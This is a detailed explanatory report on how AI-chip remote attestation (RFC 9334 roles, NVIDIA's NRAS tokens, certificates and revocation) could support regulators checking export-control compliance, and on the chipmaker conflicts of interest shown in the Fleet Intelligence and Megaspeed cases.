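# Chipmakers as Endorsers and Verifiers of Attestations Made to AI Regulators

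## How an AI chip proves its state to someone outside the data center

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of what it is and what software it started with. Google uses chip-based attestation to confirm that nobody has compromised the machines in its data centers, and some multiplayer games use a security chip to keep out cheaters. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives both examples. It proposes using similar features on AI accelerators, the specialized processors that train and run large AI models, to enforce export controls and, later, other regulations and international agreements.

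The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which is RFC 9334 of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the Internet's technical standards. The document describes the parties to an attestation and the messages that pass between them. It is informational and leaves the choice of protocol open.

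Suppose a regulator in state A has to check whether an operator in state B is following a rule. The operator runs 10,000 accelerators in one data center. A chipmaker in state C designed and sold them. The rule requires the operator to declare every accelerator on the site, run only firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) from an approved list, and keep each chip's debugging access closed. Inspectors could hardly examine 10,000 chips by hand every week, so the regulator wants signed reports from the chips.

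### Keys, certificates and trust anchors

Each accelerator holds a key pair. The private key makes signatures and stays inside the hardware. Anyone may have the public key, which can check signatures but not make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), drawing on earlier work by RAND, describes how the root of trust in NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, the component that nothing beneath it can check, relies on keys that the maker fuses into the chip during manufacture.

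An attacker who extracted a chip's private key could make any other machine sign as that chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as the main security issue for schemes in which a chip attests to its location, since a second chip with the stolen key could answer in place of the first. A maker that generates keys outside the chips and copies them in also has to keep every key secret at the factory. Generating the key inside the chip eases that problem, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that somebody still has to guard the path by which the public key reaches the certifier. Otherwise an attacker could substitute their own public key and have it certified as a chip's.

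The regulator in A can learn very little from a signature alone, because it can't tell whether a given public key belongs to a real accelerator or to a laptop. To solve this, the chipmaker signs a certificate for each chip. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name or a device. With the chipmaker's public key, the regulator can check all 10,000 certificates instead of confirming 10,000 keys one by one.

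The chipmaker's root key usually signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs the device certificates, perhaps through another layer of keys. Whoever checks a device certificate follows the signatures up this certificate chain until they reach a key they already accept without proof, called the trust anchor. Checking the signatures can confirm every link except the anchor, which is trusted because someone decided to add it to a store of accepted keys.

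An issuer may also need to revoke, or withdraw, a certificate before it expires, for instance when a key leaks. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) sets out the standard procedure for checking a chain and covers the older way of announcing revocations, a signed list that anyone can download. *PKIX OCSP* (Santesson, 2013) specifies the Online Certificate Status Protocol, with which a checker queries a server about one certificate and receives "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Revocation doesn't change the certificate itself, so a checker that skips this step or cannot reach the server will still see a valid signature on a revoked certificate.

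### From measurement to signed report

The chip's identity satisfies half of the rule in the example, and the firmware half requires measurements. A measurement is normally a hash, a short digest of a piece of code that changes if the code does. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a computer that starts in stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system's core. Each stage records the measurement of the next before starting it, so altered code doesn't get to record its own measurement.

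The bottom stage has nothing beneath it to measure it, so the endorser has to vouch for it. Even the best-built chip therefore depends on the word of a person or company. An accelerator also sits inside a server with a main processor and other chips, each with its own measurements. RFC 9334 treats such a server as a composite device, in which one component, called the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and sends it on.

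The chip produces evidence by signing the measurements together with its identity and settings, such as the state of debugging access. An operator could save good evidence from January and send it again in June. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that the chip must include in what it signs. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed the evidence after the verifier sent the nonce, but not when the chip took the measurements, which may date from the last restart, weeks earlier. Trustworthy clocks can help date the measurements, but many protected environments have no clock of their own.

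*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reduces the final appraisal to three checks: the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurement matches a reference the checker trusts, and the nonce is fresh. Passing them is good evidence that a genuine protected environment started with approved software, but much weaker evidence about what the machine did afterwards. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that even identifying the AI model on a machine requires someone to measure the model into the attested state, which not all deployments do today.

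*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) goes further, describing certificates that chips could use to confirm that a given model came from specified code and data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, attesting workloads on accelerators well enough for governance still needs research and development. The rule in the example requires a chip to prove only its identity, firmware and one setting, but the difficulties about trust still arise.

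### Who produces what

RFC 9334 divides the work among seven roles. The last column applies them to the example.

| Role | Consumes | Produces | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | – | Evidence | Each accelerator and its host, in B |
| Endorser | – | Endorsements | The chipmaker in C |
| Reference value provider | – | Reference values | The chipmaker in C, which writes the firmware |
| Verifier owner | – | Appraisal policy for evidence | Whoever configures the verifier |
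| Verifier | Evidence, endorsements, reference values, appraisal policy for evidence | Attestation results | Undecided |
| Relying party owner | – | Appraisal policy for attestation results | The authority in A that sets the regulator's rules |
| Relying party | Attestation results, appraisal policy for attestation results | A decision | The regulator in A |

Writers on treaties use "verifier" differently from RFC 9334. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the "Verifier" is the party that wants to know whether the other side, the "Prover", complies. In RFC 9334, that party is the relying party, and the verifier is the service that appraises evidence on its behalf. A regulator can be both, but it has to take on the job of appraising evidence deliberately.

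Endorsements and reference values are easy to confuse, partly because the same company often supplies both. An endorsement is a claim about the actual device, such as "this public key belongs to a chip we made". Reference values describe the states that a device should or should not be in. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), a draft that updates RFC 9334, adds that an endorser's judgment of a chip can change while the chip stays the same. An endorser might declare that a device with firmware measurement H is trusted and then, after someone finds a flaw in that firmware, issue a second endorsement declaring the same H untrusted. Both endorsements have valid signatures, so a party that passes them along could deliver the old one and withhold the new one. The verifier therefore needs a trusted source for the current set, or a separate way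 to learn of the change.

Neither supplier has to be the chipmaker. Manufacturers, distributors and device owners typically fill the two roles, according to IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), a draft format for such data.

The table also includes two policies, and a regulator acting as an ordinary relying party controls only the later one, which applies to attestation results. It can reject any result that reports open debugging access, but it cannot make the verifier check debugging access in the first place. That check falls under the policy for evidence, and Thaler and colleagues give the verifier owner the final say over that policy.

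### Passport or background check

Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. Birkholz and colleagues name them after familiar paperwork.

In the passport model, the accelerator sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed attestation result, which it stores and shows to the relying party when needed. In the background-check model, the accelerator sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier without examining it. The verifier then sends the result directly to the relying party.

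In the passport model, the operator delivers the verifier's result to the regulator in A. The operator cannot forge a result, because the verifier signs it, but it can withhold a failed result, repair or swap the chip, and present only the later success. It can also keep presenting an old success until the validity period runs out. The regulator can narrow these gaps by requiring short validity periods and by sending its own nonce, which the chip must sign when it presents the result. The model also has a legitimate benefit for the operator, which does not have to give a foreign authority the raw evidence. That evidence can reveal firmware versions and so help an attacker choose a target.

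With a background check, the operator can still refuse to send evidence or blame a network fault, but it plays no part in the verdict once it has sent the evidence. The regulator chooses the verifier, keeps a copy of the evidence and could ask another verifier for a second appraisal, provided that verifier accepts a nonce it did not issue. A background check seems the better default for a regulator, although whoever runs the verifier may learn which chips the regulator is checking and when.

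Under either model, whoever runs the verifier can withhold the result by declining to answer. Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier among the ways the passport model can fail, along with evidence that fails the verifier's policy and results that fail the relying party's policy. The regulator learns nothing about the operator in B from an outage in state C, but is still left without a result.

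The exposure shrinks if the regulator runs the verifier itself, which RFC 9334 allows. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023) reports that academic designs have commonly put the verifier and the relying party on one device. Industry has shifted toward running verifiers as separate online services, because collecting trusted reference values and matching them against evidence is complicated.

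### One company in several roles

RFC 9334 lets one entity hold any combination of the seven roles, and leaves it to implementers to judge whether a design stays secure "despite the lack of separation". So the chipmaker in C can certify the keys, publish the expected measurements, write the appraisal policy and run the verifier, as NVIDIA can with services for its own accelerators. The diagram would still show evidence, endorsements and reference values reaching the verifier from different boxes, but a mistake or a lie by that one company could pass through every box undetected.

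Separating the endorser and verifier roles helps less if the regulator examines only the verifier. RFC 9334 lists it as an advantage that a relying party, here the regulator, needs a trust relationship with only one entity. The regulator puts the verifier's public key in its store of trust anchors and accepts what that key signs. But the verifier has its own store, which holds the keys of the endorsers whose devices it accepts. A regulator that trusts the verifier therefore inherits the verifier's trust anchors, even if it has never seen them. RFC 9334 does not put it in those words, but it follows from how the document arranges the two stores.

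Suppose the verifier's store contains the chipmaker's root key and also, by oversight, a key from an old test line. Anyone who holds the test key can certify 500 chips that do not exist. The verifier will appraise their evidence, find a valid chain and sign 500 favorable results. The regulator cannot tell these results from the rest unless each one includes which stored key the verifier relied on.

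RFC 9334 allows the verifier to attest to its own software first, which would give the regulator some protection against malware in the verifier. This would expose a badly chosen anchor only if the measurements also covered the list of anchors. Thaler and colleagues require the verifier's policy to list trusted endorsers and specify which components each may vouch for, so that a company trusted only on the operating system cannot vouch for the hardware. Someone must still decide whom to trust, and *TrustMee* (2026), a design that packages the checking code for each hardware platform as a separate signed component, leaves that decision about signers to others.

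Instead of using a general anchor, a verifier can store the public keys of particular devices, which in the example means 10,000 entries. It then trusts those chips but no others from the same maker. To narrow trust in the same way, some owners run their own endorser. In both cases, someone must first confirm that each key belongs to the right chip, by asking the maker or examining the device.

### Where the regulator's case departs from the ordinary one

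Most attestation serves people who want it to succeed. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes security hardware standards, describes cloud customers who want continuous proof that their work runs on genuine machines. The cloud operator is willing to provide that proof because it wants their business. If a check fails, the customer can withhold its data, so the operator has a strong reason to fix the fault.

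When an attestation is made to a regulator, the relying party is checking compliance with a rule and neither owns nor rents the chip. The operator may benefit if the check gives a misleading result or fails in a way that looks innocent. Suppose 10,000 accelerators are each checked once a week, and one check in 1,000 fails through an ordinary fault. The regulator then sees about ten failures a week from an honest operator. A dishonest operator that wants to hide two altered chips can pass off their failed checks as two of those ten ordinary faults.

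The operator also has physical possession of the hardware for years. CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial versions of these features do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and it distinguished between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Protection that is adequate against a careless customer may fall well short against a state that has decided to cheat.

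The Trusted Computing Group observes that attestation does nothing for security unless someone grants or withholds something based on the result. A cloud customer can do this automatically. But the accelerators in B keep running whatever the regulator in A concludes, so the rule needs a penalty or a technical lock, such as the operating license in CNAS's proposal, which the manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew periodically. The rule must also say how long a result can be missing before it counts as a failure. With a long limit, the operator can use outages as an excuse, but with a short one, an outage at the chipmaker can put an honest operator in breach.

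No attestation result covers an accelerator that the operator never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that its workload certificates do not address undeclared clusters, and the simpler reports described here have the same limitation. An operator could have favorable results for 10,000 chips and still have an undeclared chip in another building. Finding that chip requires sales records, inspections or some other source.

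Finally, the regulator in A is not a customer of the chipmaker in C. Unless the regulator negotiates one, it has no contract that obliges the chipmaker to keep a verifier running, publish reference values for the firmware in use in B, or warn the regulator when a signing key leaks. The operator has bought 10,000 accelerators, so it is in a much better position to ask for these commitments.

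## What a regulator trusts today when it accepts a chipmaker's verdict

In the example of the 10,000 accelerators, NVIDIA can stand in for the chipmaker in state C. It runs three online services for its data-center GPUs (graphics processors, a common kind of AI accelerator). The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) appraises evidence, the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service provides reference values, and an OCSP service reports whether certificates are still valid. NVIDIA's attestation grew out of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the cloud operator whose machines process it.

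A regulator would be an unusual user of these services. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, US and UK have all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures, and none has set up an independent technical check.

NVIDIA describes attestation as "independent confirmation that systems are authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". That description is fair for a cloud customer, who mainly needs a check on the cloud operator. But NVIDIA both endorses the chip and appraises it, so the confirmation is not independent of NVIDIA.

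### From the device key to the signed token

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a chain of five certificates leading from the identity key fused into each GPU up to NVIDIA's root. The paper is by outside researchers, who worked out much of the design from driver code and experiments. The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for running AI inside protected hardware, the GPU derives this key during startup from measurements of its boot hardware, then signs the new public key with the identity key.

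NVIDIA has published more about who holds the issuing keys for its switch trays, the units that connect GPUs within a rack, than for the GPUs themselves. It keeps the root key in an internal certificate service and the next key in the chain at its headquarters (NVIDIA, 2026). Below them, each manufacturing facility has several issuing keys of its own, which directly certify the devices. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four such issuing certificates for one type of tray. If GPU production follows the same pattern, a regulator that accepts the root certificate also relies on key handling at every plant.

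An attestation begins when the regulator or the operator sends the GPU a nonce through the driver on the host server. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records, most usefully hashes of firmware and configuration, along with data identifying the driver and firmware versions. NVIDIA lists what the measurements cover: fixed hardware settings, firmware, the state of the hardware as it initializes, its state while running, microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU, and some signed proprietary data. The verifier then does the following:

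1. It checks the GPU's certificate chain and asks the OCSP service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in it.
2. It checks the signature on the report and compares the nonce with the one sent.
3. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and fetches the manifests for those versions from the RIM service.
4. It checks the signatures on the manifests, which lead to a separate NVIDIA root.
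5. It compares the measurements with the values that the manifests allow.

When NRAS is the verifier, it signs the verdict, which NVIDIA packages as an Entity Attestation Token, a standard format for signed claims about a device. There is one overall token for the request and another for each GPU. The overall token includes a hash of each device token, so an operator can't replace a bad device token with a good one from another day without being detected. To check NRAS's signature, the regulator needs NRAS's public keys, which also come from NVIDIA, at an address listed in its *Attestation API V3* index.

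### Who fills each role

The table assumes that the regulator in A accepts tokens from NRAS.

| RATS role | Who fills it now | Key or service | What a false statement would make the regulator believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | The GPU and its host, in B | The GPU's attestation key | That the GPU runs approved firmware with debugging closed |
| Endorser | NVIDIA | Device root and issuing keys, plus the OCSP service | That an imitation is a genuine GPU, or that a stolen key is still sound |
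| Reference value provider | NVIDIA | RIM service and the keys that sign manifests | That altered firmware is the expected firmware |
| Verifier owner | NVIDIA | The appraisal policy inside NRAS | That a pass covers checks which NRAS never made |
| Verifier | NVIDIA | NRAS and its token-signing key | That a GPU passed, even if it sent no evidence |
| Relying party owner | The authority in A | Its policy for attestation results | That a pass satisfies the rule, when the policy asks for too little |
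| Relying party | The regulator in A | NRAS's public keys, held as trust anchors | Nothing new, though its own false finding would mislead others |

Some of these failures would be easier to discover than others. Suppose someone steals the token-signing key and signs 10,000 passing verdicts without using a GPU. A regulator that keeps only the tokens could not detect the fraud. If it also requires the raw evidence, it can recheck the GPUs' signatures with its own software, and it would discover the fraud because there would be no GPU signatures to check.

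Raw evidence is much less help against a false endorsement or a false reference value, because a second check would use the same certificates and manifests and reach the same wrong answer. To catch a false reference value, the regulator would need to know which code produces the hash. Anyone can query the RIM service, as IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows by working through the manifest for an NVIDIA network card. That manifest contains four hashes and a short value that NVIDIA has not documented for the product. The regulator can confirm that a hash from the card matches one from NVIDIA, but it can't learn from the match what the firmware does. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* similarly attributes the difficulty of a full security review of the GPUs to proprietary components and the lack of public specifications.

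NVIDIA runs NRAS inside a protected environment that is itself attested, a precaution that RFC 9334 allows. This does little to protect against a mistake in the policy that NVIDIA loads into that environment.

The equipment's owner may also be unable to use a different endorser. NVIDIA (2026) states that it does not support attestation certificates from anyone else for the external security chips in its networking systems.

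### Reading a token claim by claim

Intel (2026) publishes a sample token because its own attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, passes GPU evidence to NRAS and includes the answer in its own result. The sample covers two GPUs of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. These are the claims that matter most for the rule in the example:

| Claim | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The address of NRAS | NRAS issued the token |
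| `eat_nonce` | A long number, the same for both GPUs | The nonce used for this request |
| `hwmodel` | GB100 | The hardware model |
| `ueid` | A different number for each GPU | The identity of the individual device |
| `secboot` | true | Secure boot, which restricts startup to signed firmware, is on |
| `dbgstat` | disabled | The GPU's debugging facilities are off |
| `measres` | success | The measurements match the reference values |
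| Device certificate | valid, OCSP status "good", expires December 31, 9999 | NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates |
| Driver and firmware versions | 590.48.01 and 97.00.D9.00.35 | Which manifests apply |
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | true | The request as a whole passed |

Intel calls the overall result the primary field for a pass or fail decision. That may suit a customer, but a regulator should be wary of relying on it alone. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines it only as showing whether the attestation succeeded and doesn't list the failures that would make it false. NVIDIA could change which failures count without renaming the claim.

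The rule in the example requires firmware from the regulator's approved list, but `measres` compares the GPU with NVIDIA's values for whatever version the GPU reports. An old version with a known flaw can pass by matching its old manifest, if NVIDIA still serves that manifest and has not revoked the certificate behind it. To exclude the old version, a regulator has to compare the two version numbers with its own list.

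A certificate can also be on hold, a revocation that the issuer may later lift. NVIDIA reports a hold in a separate warning claim. The regulator's policy should specify whether a GPU whose certificate is on hold complies, is in breach or gets a grace period, since NVIDIA could have placed the hold for reasons unrelated to the rule.

The regulator should write its own definitions into the policy, because a chipmaker's published definitions may not match the claims in its tokens. Under NVIDIA's published definition, the claim `x-nvidia-gpu-arch-check` is true if the GPU belongs to the Ampere or Hopper generation, but in Intel's sample it is true for two Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA most likely extended the check without updating the description, which is harmless here. But a regulator that had copied the definition into a legal rule would now have tokens that contradict the rule.

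A request to Intel's service can cover at most eight GPUs, so a weekly check of all 10,000 GPUs at the site would take 1,250 requests. The regulator should compare the device identities across all the requests. Otherwise an operator with 9,990 working GPUs could include ten of them twice and appear to have 10,000.

### A certificate that never expires

The year 9999 in the sample is deliberate. Cooper's 2008 certificate profile prescribes it for certificates with no well-defined end. A GPU has no clock that forces it to renew its identity and may stay in service for many years, so a device certificate without an end date is a reasonable engineering choice. By contrast, the certificates for the driver and firmware manifests in the same token expire in late 2027.

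A regulator cannot rely on certificate expiry to remove a GPU from the set of trusted devices. If someone extracts a GPU's identity key in 2027, the key's certificate will still be unexpired in 2040, and only revocation can end trust in it.

NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the OCSP service shows an example response that is valid for one day, from September 11 to September 12, 2024. NVIDIA's own responder signed it using a three-year certificate, which is marked so that checkers need not ask whether it has been revoked. Anyone who stole the responder's key could therefore keep calling revoked GPUs "good" until the certificate expired or checkers stopped accepting it.

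The documentation's sample command for such a query turns off the nonce and the verification of the response. This is fine for looking at the format but unsafe for enforcement, because someone on the network could forge a "good" answer or replay an old one. NRAS's tokens include claims showing that the nonce matched and that the response was valid, and the regulator should require both.

### What a pass leaves open

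If NVIDIA's statements are true and nobody has extracted the GPU's key, the sample token is good evidence that a genuine Blackwell GPU responded to this nonce. It is also evidence that the GPU's measured state matched NVIDIA's values, with secure boot on and debugging off. That covers most of what the rule requires for an individual GPU.

The token has no claim for location, so the operator of the site in B could forward the regulator's nonce to a genuine GPU in another country and return its answer as if it came from the site. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, raised a related problem in a conference talk in June. They said it is an open challenge for rack-sized machines to bind separate components into one trusted system and so prevent relay and substitution attacks.

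Evidence about location has to come from somewhere else. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a method that uses timing measurements inside the GPU to recognize individual chips and public network landmarks to estimate roughly where they are. Alpay and Alpay developed it partly because many rented accelerators offer ordinary tenants no vendor attestation. A regulator should expect to encounter some of these accelerators too, so the rule has to cover GPUs that cannot produce a token as well as GPUs that fail attestation.

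NVIDIA's list of claims also omits the workload, so a GPU training a prohibited model can produce the same attestation results as one predicting the weather. The list doesn't cover the owner, the sale or any export license either, so a smuggled GPU will pass as easily as one bought legally, unless NVIDIA has learned of the smuggling and revoked the GPU's certificate.

The "driver" measurements in the token don't cover the whole driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that the check against the RIM service still passed after they loaded a modified kernel module, a part of the driver that runs on the host's main processor. A reply explained that the measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. This is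 only a forum exchange, but the explanation fits NVIDIA's own description of the measured parts, which mentions driver microcode and not the driver itself. The gap may be tolerable for a rule about GPU firmware, but a rule that depended on host software, such as a program that logs training jobs, would also need evidence from the main processor.

The operator also controls the host while the GPU is working. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examined 1,588 types of command that the driver sends to the GPU in its confidential mode. The commands were encrypted, but most of their metadata was not. The researchers concluded that a hostile host could alter this metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands. This attack does not change the firmware, so a new attestation would not reveal it.

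A failed result needs as much caution as a passing one. NVIDIA introduced a repair for faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs, and the repair changes the measurements used in attestation. NVIDIA warned that drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognize the change, so a genuine GPU can fail attestation after being repaired. A regulator that saw only the failed result might mistake an honest operator's repair for tampering.

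An older version of the NRAS token could help settle such a case, since its claims listed the measurements that didn't match, with the expected and actual values. The current list of claims, for version 3, doesn't include these. A regulator that expects to defend its findings before a court or treaty body should therefore keep the raw report and the manifests.

### What NVIDIA learns, and on what terms

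Under its privacy notice for NRAS, NVIDIA collects the caller's IP address, the GPU's unique identity and the device certificates. It uses them to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and deletes them when it no longer needs them for those purposes. The notice sets no fixed retention period. The terms for NVIDIA's free research tier (NVIDIA, 2025) also list the "device unique identity key pair" among the data collected. This is probably loose drafting, because collecting the private key would defeat the purpose of keeping it in the chip.

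If the regulator in A calls NRAS directly, NVIDIA may be able to work out from its sales records whose GPUs the regulator is checking. The regulator could instead have the operator make the call, though it would lose some advantages of the background-check model. It could also appraise the evidence on its own premises. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the cloud route as the most secure and the simplest to operate, but a regulator worried about NVIDIA itself can't rely on that ranking alone.

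The free tier of NRAS is not a suitable basis for enforcement. Its January 2025 terms limit use to internal testing, development and research, exclude production use, and provide the service "AS-IS" without a service-level agreement. They also forbid using the output to develop competing products without NVIDIA's written approval. That clause might restrict a public authority that used NRAS results to test its own verifier, especially if it hired a company to build the verifier. NVIDIA also offers commercial licenses, which a regulator can buy.

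### How other chipmakers divide the work

A GPU in confidential mode depends on a protected environment on the host's main processor, which is usually made by Intel or AMD. Intel describes its own service and NVIDIA's NRAS as two independent verifiers. They are separate from each other, but a regulator that accepts the combined token is relying on Intel to appraise the Intel processor and NVIDIA to appraise the NVIDIA GPU.

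Intel also provides certificates that let others do the appraisal. As *EnclaveX* describes, a component on the processor signs the report with an attestation key, and an Intel Provisioning Certification Key signs that attestation key. A verifier can follow the chain up to Intel's root without asking Intel for a verdict. In 2025, Intel closed the Intel Attestation Service, which had issued verdicts for an older scheme. Anyone who had built a procedure around that service had to move to another one.

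AMD certifies a signing key for each server processor and distributes the certificates through its Key Distribution Service. Unlike NVIDIA, it normally leaves the appraisal to the customer or a cloud provider, so a regulator can choose the verifier from the start. AMD is still the endorser, and a false certificate from it would do as much damage as one from NVIDIA.

Google verifies attestations from processors that it did not make. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* names Google's confidential computing service as the issuer of the tokens and lists protected environments from AMD and Intel among the permitted hardware models. This separates the verifier from the chipmaker. But where the machines are in Google's own data centers, Google is both the verifier and the operator, which is worse for a regulator that is checking Google.

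The permitted models in those tokens do not include Google's own AI accelerator, the TPU. Such a token can therefore identify the type of protected host, but it contains no verdict on a TPU attached to it. Tokens for AMD's server processors likewise do not cover AMD's AI accelerators, which are separate products. Before a regulator could write a rule like the one in the example for AMD's or Huawei's accelerators, it would have to obtain the maker's root certificate, reference values and revocation data, and find a verifier that accepts them.

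## When the seller of the chips also judges compliance

When the regulator in A accepts a verdict from the chipmaker in C, it relies on a company to report on its own customer. Reporting a breach can cost the chipmaker money, because it may have to stop selling to the operator in B and its home government may restrict sales to the whole region. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the department sees a higher risk there of chips being diverted to buyers or places that the export rules forbid. NVIDIA had said in July that the proposal could have a material impact on its business, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

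A chipmaker that misses a breach keeps the customer and may never be penalized. Suppose it expects $200 million in profit from the operator in B and would lose all of it by reporting. If it stays silent, someone else exposes the breach later with probability p, and the chipmaker then loses an amount F in fines, lost licenses and damage to its reputation. A company that cared only about money would report when p × F is greater than $200 million. F would have to exceed $4 billion if p is 5%, but only $400 million if p is 50%. Real companies also have employees with consciences and legal duties, but a regulator can change p and F much more easily than those.

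A chipmaker sometimes has the opposite incentive. If it fears losing its export license, it may prefer to fail doubtful cases, especially when the operator bought its accelerators second-hand and is not a customer.

Either kind of bias can affect a check without a forged token or a false statement. Someone has to decide which devices the check covers, what counts as a pass, how to classify an anomaly and when to tell the regulator, and a chipmaker can lean one way on each decision. NVIDIA faced all four decisions in 2025 and 2026.

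### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers who manage large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA, the agent streams data on power, temperature, usage and errors to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. For the integrity check, the agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NRAS, which returns a pass or fail to the cloud service. The check runs daily or on demand. The agent cannot change the server's settings, and NVIDIA has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

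The tool monitors three generations of GPU but attests only the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The oldest, Hopper, includes the H100. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s despite the export controls, according to New York Times reporting cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. NRAS can appraise Hopper GPUs, so the hardware does not prevent the check. NVIDIA may have a sound engineering reason for excluding Hopper, but a regulator should ask for it, because smugglers are known to trade these chips.

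NVIDIA estimates a GPU's location from its telemetry and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Transformer explains the general method. A server at a known location sends a challenge to the chip and measures how long the chip takes to return an answer that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 1,500 kilometers in 5 milliseconds, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network can also delay the answer from a nearby chip.

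This protection depends on the GPU itself signing the timed answer. A delay that only the agent records is weaker evidence, because the operator controls the server the agent runs on. NVIDIA's post describes GPU signatures for the integrity check but does not explain how the tool estimates location. Someone also has to set the maximum acceptable delay. A strict limit would fail honest operators on poor networks, but loosening it could let a GPU across a border pass.

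The tool was optional at first. By early November 2026, NVIDIA was reportedly requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to GPUs. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes NVIDIA's statement that customers can use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. NVIDIA also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

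The announcement does extend oversight, but NVIDIA set its limits. It applies to neoclouds, so it excludes a foreign manufacturer or ministry with its own data center. NVIDIA said the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, while the company operates hundreds of thousands in its own cloud alone. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a customer that refuses. The audits mentioned in the announcement are American, so the regulator in A would have to negotiate its own access to the records.

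### What NVIDIA counted at Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a data-center operator based in Singapore. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linked it to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. The US Justice Department is investigating whether the company diverted NVIDIA's chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export rules.

The US government opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025, investigators asked NVIDIA for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list. The dates come from a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments, which Hindustan Times summarized in *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’ list*.

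NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nevertheless continued to reassure the public. In November 2025 he told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Asked about Megaspeed in an interview on October 29, 2026, he said, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026).

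Five weeks later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgment of the smuggling. He said that NVIDIA had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, and that Megaspeed had blocked some of NVIDIA's inspections. He explained that new machines often stay in their boxes for weeks or months, and that NVIDIA got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports.

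Huang's October claim and his December testimony can both be true. NVIDIA may have finished the count after Megaspeed blocked the earlier inspections, or it may have counted every GPU that Megaspeed had deployed, which would leave out any still in boxes. The number of installed GPUs can reveal diversion only when someone compares it with the number sold. A regulator that receives such an assurance should ask how many GPUs the company sold to the operator, how many its inspectors identified individually, and how it accounts for the rest.

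Even a complete count of servers can mislead, because empty shells can pass for working machines. US prosecutors have accused people associated with Super Micro, a server builder, of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with NVIDIA chips. The alleged scheme used false paperwork and empty server shells, and the real servers were moved elsewhere after inspections.

A missing GPU might be a spare, a faulty unit or a diverted one, and someone has to decide which. NVIDIA has made a similar judgment on a larger scale. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review in early October 2026 that the diversion discovered so far was insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. That may be accurate, but a regulator checking one operator needs to know about 300 missing GPUs even if they don't affect the balance between two countries.

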